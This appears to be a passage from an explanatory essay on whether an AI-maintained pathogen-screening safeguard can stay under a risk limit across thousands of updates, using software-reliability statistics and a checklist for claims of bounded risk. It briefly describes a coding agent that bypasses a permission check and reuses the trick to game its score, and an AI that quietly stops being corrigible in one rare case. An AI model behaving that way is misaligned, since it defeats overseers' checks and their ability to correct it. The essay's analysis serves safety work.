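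A reader asked in the comments why there could not be a middle stage, in which the AI begins to notice an unwanted change in itself and reports it. The reply was that this could happen, but that most such changes would come quickly, because an AI that stops endorsing a habit can drop it at once. Another reader objected that people often take years to change a habit or leave a religion. According to the essay, repeated testing and fixing would almost certainly fail. That estimate comes from imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging by feel how likely each one is. The essay acknowledges that this method could exaggerate the danger.

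The essay is about AI that grows far more capable while it helps with research on itself, which a safeguard doesn't need to do. A safeguard's world would change slowly, with more than a year between updates, so a middle stage seems more likely than in the essay's scenario. But 10,000 years is a long time to cover with tests, and some changes give no warning. For instance, an AI could resolve to obey its overseers in every case except one that will probably never arise. Its behaviour would stay the same, so nobody would correct it, but it would no longer be corrigible.

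Corrigibility also depends on the people doing the correcting. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple cases, a strongly corrigible AI has to work out what humans value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) asks whether human values have a basin of attraction. If they don't, a perfectly corrigible AI would follow its overseers wherever their values drifted. This problem is milder for a screening program than for an AI that governs a society, because people are unlikely to start wanting pandemics. However, the number of harmless orders they are willing to delay could easily change.

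### Twenty rounds and seven thousand

Gong and colleagues use *evolutionary safety* for the study of how safety survives, weakens or recovers as AI systems build on the results of their own improvement. They sort the evidence into six kinds of risk:

- The system's priorities shift away from its goals.
- Later updates build on earlier errors.
- False or harmful information enters the system's memory.
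- A safety rule weakens while performance improves.
- The evaluator changes or is biased.
- Unsafe traits pass to other systems or to successors.

One example is a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the trick as a reusable skill and gets a high score by using it. A later model trained on the agent's work may learn the trick too.

Gong and colleagues' review includes no experiments, and much of the work it cites concerns a single round of training or a single kind of attack. They say these studies do not necessarily show that risk builds up over repeated self-improvement. To test whether it does, they propose starting two identical systems on the same tasks, letting one update and freezing the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a frozen teacher for this kind of comparison.

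| Study or case | One round | Number of rounds | Frozen comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, answers written with the cue | One training step on one answer | 60 to 120 | Yes |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, answers written without the cue | One training step on one answer | 400 to 1,000 | No |
| Sahoo and colleagues | One revised answer to a task | Up to 20 | No |
| Example safeguard | One tested and installed update | About 7,000 | Not applicable |

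A single run of 20 updates is too short to distinguish drift with correction from drift without it. After 20 updates, the typical distance is 0.045 without correction and 0.030 with it, while after 7,000 updates it is 0.84 without correction and 0.03 with it. Many parallel runs of 20 updates would reveal that difference, but they would not reveal a slight push. A push of 0.00014 per update is enough to reach the limit in 7,000 updates, but it adds only 0.003 in 20. That is about as large as the uncertainty in the average of 189 parallel runs.

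A short experiment can also miss rare jumps. Sahoo and colleagues count 3,780 cycles in all. If one cycle in 10,000 produced a disastrous jump, the chance of seeing at least one in that many cycles would be about 31%.

Longer runs of the same experiments would not settle the matter either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models became more harmful at first, then broke down, repeating the same words or producing nonsense. Any reasonable gate would reject such a model long before update 7,000. What happened to the safeguard after that would depend on how its engineers responded, and neither experiment included their response.

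## Finding the numbers and judging a claim

The example's flaw chance of 1 in 10,000 per update is an invented number, and none of the experiments described so far ran long enough to replace it with a measured one. Anyone who claims that a real safeguard stays under its limit will need better evidence. Software engineers have counted how often changes go wrong and found rates far higher than the example's.

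### How often real changes go wrong

Operating systems are fairly similar to a safeguard because they are complex and experts maintain them for decades. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, studied bug fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs that appeared after release were wrong and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several processes run at once, were wrong 39% of the time. Many of the people responsible did not know the code well, and 27% of the bad fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved.

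Capers Jones, who has written on aging software, estimated a lower average of about 7% of repairs adding a new defect, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011). He also estimated that the share has passed 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. One bad repair can also lead to another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues studied cases where a change breaks a working feature and the fix for that breaks something else.

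All of these figures describe code from before AI wrote much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%, and the number of changes roughly tripled. The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly.

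The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that it misses defects and incidents. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones. The revert rate is also a weak measure for a safeguard because engineers only undo changes whose faults they have noticed, and the dangerous flaws are the ones nobody has noticed.

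Industry figures that count failures directly look worse, though they are weak evidence. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per code change rose 3.4-fold as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many changes fail. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, links AI adoption to both faster delivery and less stable software.

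Going from a 20% error rate to 1 in 10,000 requires a 2,000-fold cut. But the field rates are not forecasts for a safeguard. They count all mistakes that affected users, and most would not let a pathogen through. If one in a hundred would, the rate of fatal flaws would be 1 in 500. The rates also describe changes that passed ordinary testing, and a safeguard could add more checks. Three further checks that each caught 92% of flaws would cut the rate about 2,000-fold, provided that their misses were independent.

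However, a flaw that lets through one rare toxin might not show up in any of these statistics, because nobody would trigger it during the study. The studies also don't cover software that AI has maintained for centuries. The field data are most useful for estimating what reaches the gate, and separate evidence is needed to estimate how much gets past it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard has made n updates without a flaw. If each update independently had a chance p of being flawed, the survival product puts the chance of that record at about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. Any p above 3/n would make the record less than 5% likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on p. The 99% limit is 4.6/n.

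The next table applies this to the example, with an update every 1.4 years.

| Clean updates | Time needed | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of a flaw in 7,000 updates at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 years | 3 in 100 | almost 100% |
| 7,000 | 10,000 years | 1 in 2,300 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 42,000 years | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 2.1 million | 3 million years | 1.4 in a million | 1% |

Even a flawless record over the safeguard's whole 10,000 years would not be enough to confirm that p was as low as 1 in 10,000. Splitting the 1% risk budget equally across updates requires a p of 1.4 in a million. Supporting that figure from the record alone would take about 300 times as many flawless updates as the safeguard will ever make.

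Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades ago. To show by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) stated their conclusion in their title, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

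Engineers can test for less strict targets. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on 1 demand in 1,000. About 3,000 test demands without a failure would support that target with 95% confidence, and a test rig can produce them in a reasonable time. The safeguard is harder to test because its target is hundreds of times stricter and each trial is a whole update.

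### Measuring the gate instead

Engineers can get more trials by planting flaws in practice updates and counting how many the gate catches. Suppose that 20% of proposed updates are flawed, as in the operating-system data, and that the target is to let through no more than 1.4 flawed updates per million proposed. The gate may then miss only 7 flaws in a million. To show this by the 3/n rule, it would have to catch about 430,000 planted flaws in a row. That is a lot of tests, but an automated system could run them in far less than three million years.

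The result is only as good as the planted flaws. If they resemble mistakes engineers already know about, the test measures how well the gate catches familiar mistakes. An AI that wrote both the gate and the planted flaws might overlook the same kinds of mistakes in both.

The 3/n rule also assumes that test results are independent, and failures often cluster. A program might fail on every order from one laboratory, or whenever one database is out of date. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers. One is x, the chance of failing on any given test, and the other is λ, the chance that a failure follows immediately after a failure. The chance of n clean tests in a row is then

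(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

If λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another, equals the overall failure rate x, the tests are independent. Suppose a screening program misjudges 1% of orders. If its failures are independent, it has about 1 chance in 23,000 of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If λ is 99%, so that failures come in runs of about a hundred, the chance is 90%. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

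More testing does not always help either. Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a long run of tests without failures eventually lowers confidence in the system unless the assessor had enough confidence before testing began.

A simple case shows how passing more tests can lower an assessor's confidence in a program. The assessor is 90% sure that the program misjudges 1 order in 10,000 at random. They give the other 10% to the possibility that it misjudges 1% of orders, all in a stretch so long that a series of tests would find either only failures or none. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the lower failure rate falls to 77%, and after 50,000 it falls to 6%. A program with random failures at that rate would probably have failed by then, so the clean results fit the higher rate better. The assessor could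 avoid this by also allowing for a program with no faults, which would explain the clean results best.

### What a good record says about the next version

An operator usually wants a forecast. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after k clean updates the chance that the next m are also clean is

(k + 1)/(k + m + 1)

A record of 7,000 clean updates gives only an even chance that the next 7,000 will all be clean. A 99% chance would require a record of about 693,000 clean updates.

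Even this depends on the starting assumption. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the equal-chances assumption with a more cautious method. The assessor commits to only a few statements, such as the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and then takes the worst forecast consistent with them. Under the equal-chances assumption, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. The cautious method requires between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the statements chosen.

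Following earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, Salako and Muhammad recommend keeping a failure on the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing, rather than restarting the count from zero. One failure then roughly doubles the required number of demands under the equal-chances assumption, from 4,602 to 9,229. For some cautious starting beliefs, no number of clean demands after a failure is enough. In a safeguard, the gate's record should include any flaw that got past the gate, even if monitors caught it and engineers rolled it back before it did harm.

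All of this applies to one system that stays the same, and each update produces a new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how much of the old version's record carries over. Let a be the old version's known chance of failing on a demand, and c the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version is exactly as bad as the old one with probability c, and otherwise fails every time. Its expected chance of failure is then at most

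1 − (1 − a) × c

If the old version fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse, the upper bound on the new version's chance of failing on a demand is 1.1%. If the assessor is 90% sure, the bound is 10%. The old version's record hardly affects either figure, because the doubt about the new version is so much larger than the old failure rate.

These doubts add up over a series of updates. With 7,000 replacements and a 1% limit on the total, the chance that a new version is worse than the one it replaces can average at most 1.4 in a million. This is the same as the per-update budget, so a good track record does not relax it.

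Testing the new version reduces the doubt, but only to a floor. The next table gives Littlewood and colleagues' figures for the worst-case expected chance of failure per demand. In both columns the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

| Clean tests of the new version | No further belief about the old version | 50% chance that the old version has no faults at all |
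|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

Unless the assessor gives some probability that the old version has no faults, the figure never drops below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new version passes. The assessor has never claimed that the old version is better than that, and a cautious reading assumes nothing beyond the assessor's claims. Proof is valuable here because it can justify some probability of no faults. Littlewood and colleagues say that the best way to estimate that probability is still an open question.

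They also warn against using the old version's record as the starting estimate for the new one, even when the assessor is certain the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, with 100,000 clean tests of the new version, this shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is about 26 in a million. The shortcut can be too optimistic because "no worse" allows for a version that has gone from terrible to mediocre. A terrible version would soon fail its tests, but a mediocre one can pass a great many, so it remains a plausible possibility for much longer.

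Designers can raise c by how they build an update. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of adding checks to an old system without removing anything, which justifies strong confidence that the result is no worse. Requiring both the old and new screening programs to approve each order justifies the same confidence about stopping dangerous orders. A small doubt remains because the added part could interfere with the old one.

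### When nobody knows the rate

The assessor may end up with several possible failure rates and no way to choose between them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the safeguard's failure rate is 1 in 10 million per year, and a 10% chance that a hidden weakness makes it 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 years, the safeguard has a 0.1% chance of failing at the lower rate and is almost certain to fail at the higher one. The overall chance of failure is about 10%, nearly all of it from the possible hidden weakness.

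Replacing the two cases with a single hazard gives the wrong chance of failure. The most likely hazard gives 0.1%, which is a hundred times too low. The average of the two hazards, about 1 in 10,000 per year, gives 63%, which is too high because a bad safeguard can fail only once and will probably have done so within a few thousand years.

Critics of Yudkowsky's independence assumption made a similar point. The system either has a defect that corrupts its changes or it doesn't, so each clean change is some evidence that it doesn't. They are right about the two-case example, where the risk levels off near 10%, the chance that the safeguard was bad from the start, rather than rising towards certainty.

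But that figure is still ten times the limit, and more careful updating later would not lower it if the weakness is in the design. Early successes are also good evidence only against large defects. A defect that spoils 30% of updates would leave ten in a row clean only 3% of the time, whereas one that spoils 1 in 10,000 would almost always do so. A defect in the part that judges updates may also let in further defects, so the failure rate could rise over time.

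Waiting helps, but slowly. After a thousand years without a failure, the chance that the safeguard is the bad one has fallen from 10% to about 4%. It takes about 2,500 years without a failure before the chance of failing in the next 10,000 drops below 1%. At the start, the risk of a catastrophe during those 2,500 years is 9%.

Engineers would do much better to learn from systems whose failure is harmless. Suppose they run a hundred practice copies for 50 years, with the same design and update process, screening imaginary orders. If the weakness is present, the chance that no copy fails in those 5,000 combined years is under 1%, so a clean result would cut the chance of the bad case from 10% to less than 0.1%. This works for a weakness that is there from the beginning. It gives little evidence about one that appears only after 3,000 years of updates, because no practice copy is that old, and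 imaginary orders may not include the ones that matter.

### When the argument is wrong

The most extreme figures raise a different problem. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as a case. When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be far larger than the risk it calculates. The full probability of failure has two parts:

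P(failure) = P(argument sound) × P(failure if sound) + P(argument unsound) × P(failure if unsound)

The three copies of the safeguard had a 1 in a billion chance of all failing at once if their failures were independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong, and that in that case 10% of failures are shared. The three copies would then have a 13% chance of failing together, which makes the total chance about 0.65%. The 1 in a billion adds almost nothing to that total, and doubt about one assumption uses up two-thirds of the risk budget.

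The two rates in the last example can be read the same way, with the bad case being that the safety argument is wrong. If failure is nearly certain in that case, a 1% limit requires more than 99% confidence in the argument, however small the calculated risk. That standard is hard to meet for a claim about 10,000 years, since even the formally verified systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had bugs in the parts around the proofs.

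Designers can reduce both factors. A second argument based on different premises makes it less likely that the whole safeguard rests on a mistake, although the two arguments can still share a false premise. Holding orders when in doubt, keeping old versions and running drills reduce the chance of failure when the argument is wrong. These measures do some good even when nobody knows what the mistake is, so a safeguard should have them even if its calculated risk is acceptable without them.

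### Questions to put to a claim of bounded risk

The questions are in this order because a claim that fails an early one usually has no figure to test with the later ones.

1. What is the limit on the total risk, and over what period? The claim fails if it gives only a risk per year or per update, or says that the risk is "bounded" without saying by how much.

2. Does the limit apply to the catastrophe itself? It fails if the figure is for something easier to measure, such as false acceptances or average score, and nothing connects that to the chance of letting a pathogen through.

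3. What does the claim say about decay? It fails if a safeguard that rejected every update would satisfy it.

4. Which parts does it leave out? The gate, the monitors, the stored versions and the specification all need maintenance too. It fails if any of them appears in the calculation as permanently perfect.

5. What happens if there are ten times as many updates as planned? It fails if every update has the same risk allowance and nothing limits how many there can be.

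6. Where does the flaw rate come from? It fails if the rate is a target, a figure from a different kind of software, or an inference from fewer clean trials than 3 divided by the rate.

7. Which errors have to be independent? It fails if the result comes from multiplying small probabilities together, for tests, copies or reviewers, and sharing 1% of the errors would break the limit.

8. Which flaws could the monitors never see? It fails if the only detection rate comes from flaws that somebody detected.

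9. What does each new version have to match, and who can change that standard? It fails if reviewers compare each version only with the one before, or if the AI under review can edit the tests, the budget or the evaluator.

10. What is the total if the rates are wrong? It fails if one best guess for the hazard goes into the formula and the less likely, much worse values are left out.

11. How likely is the argument itself to be mistaken, and what would happen then? It fails if the claimed risk is far smaller than any believable chance of a mistake and nothing in the design would limit the damage. It also fails if its supporters can't name an observation that would make them withdraw it.
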